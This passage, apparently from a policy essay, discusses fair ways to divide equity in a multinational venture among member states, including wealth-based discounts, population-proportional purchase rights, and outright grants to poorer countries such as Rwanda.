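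A discount for wealth is therefore no longer a desert key, because it does not track what any state did, though it may be a good way to help poorer members. A discount for unearned wealth does reward states for something they did, so it is still a desert key, but it has a different desert basis. The saving state would own more than the oil state because it had saved for 31 years, even though both had paid the same amount.

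The members could instead try to make the start fair by giving every country the right to buy equity in proportion to its population, and then divide ownership by what each country pays. In a $500 billion venture, each country could buy about $61 of equity per person, or nearly $900 million for Rwanda. But if the equity sells at a fair price, the right to buy it is worth almost nothing on the first day, and Rwanda would still need the money. To make the start fair for poorer countries, the venture would have to give them some equity outright, as the Forethought plan does for countries in good standing.
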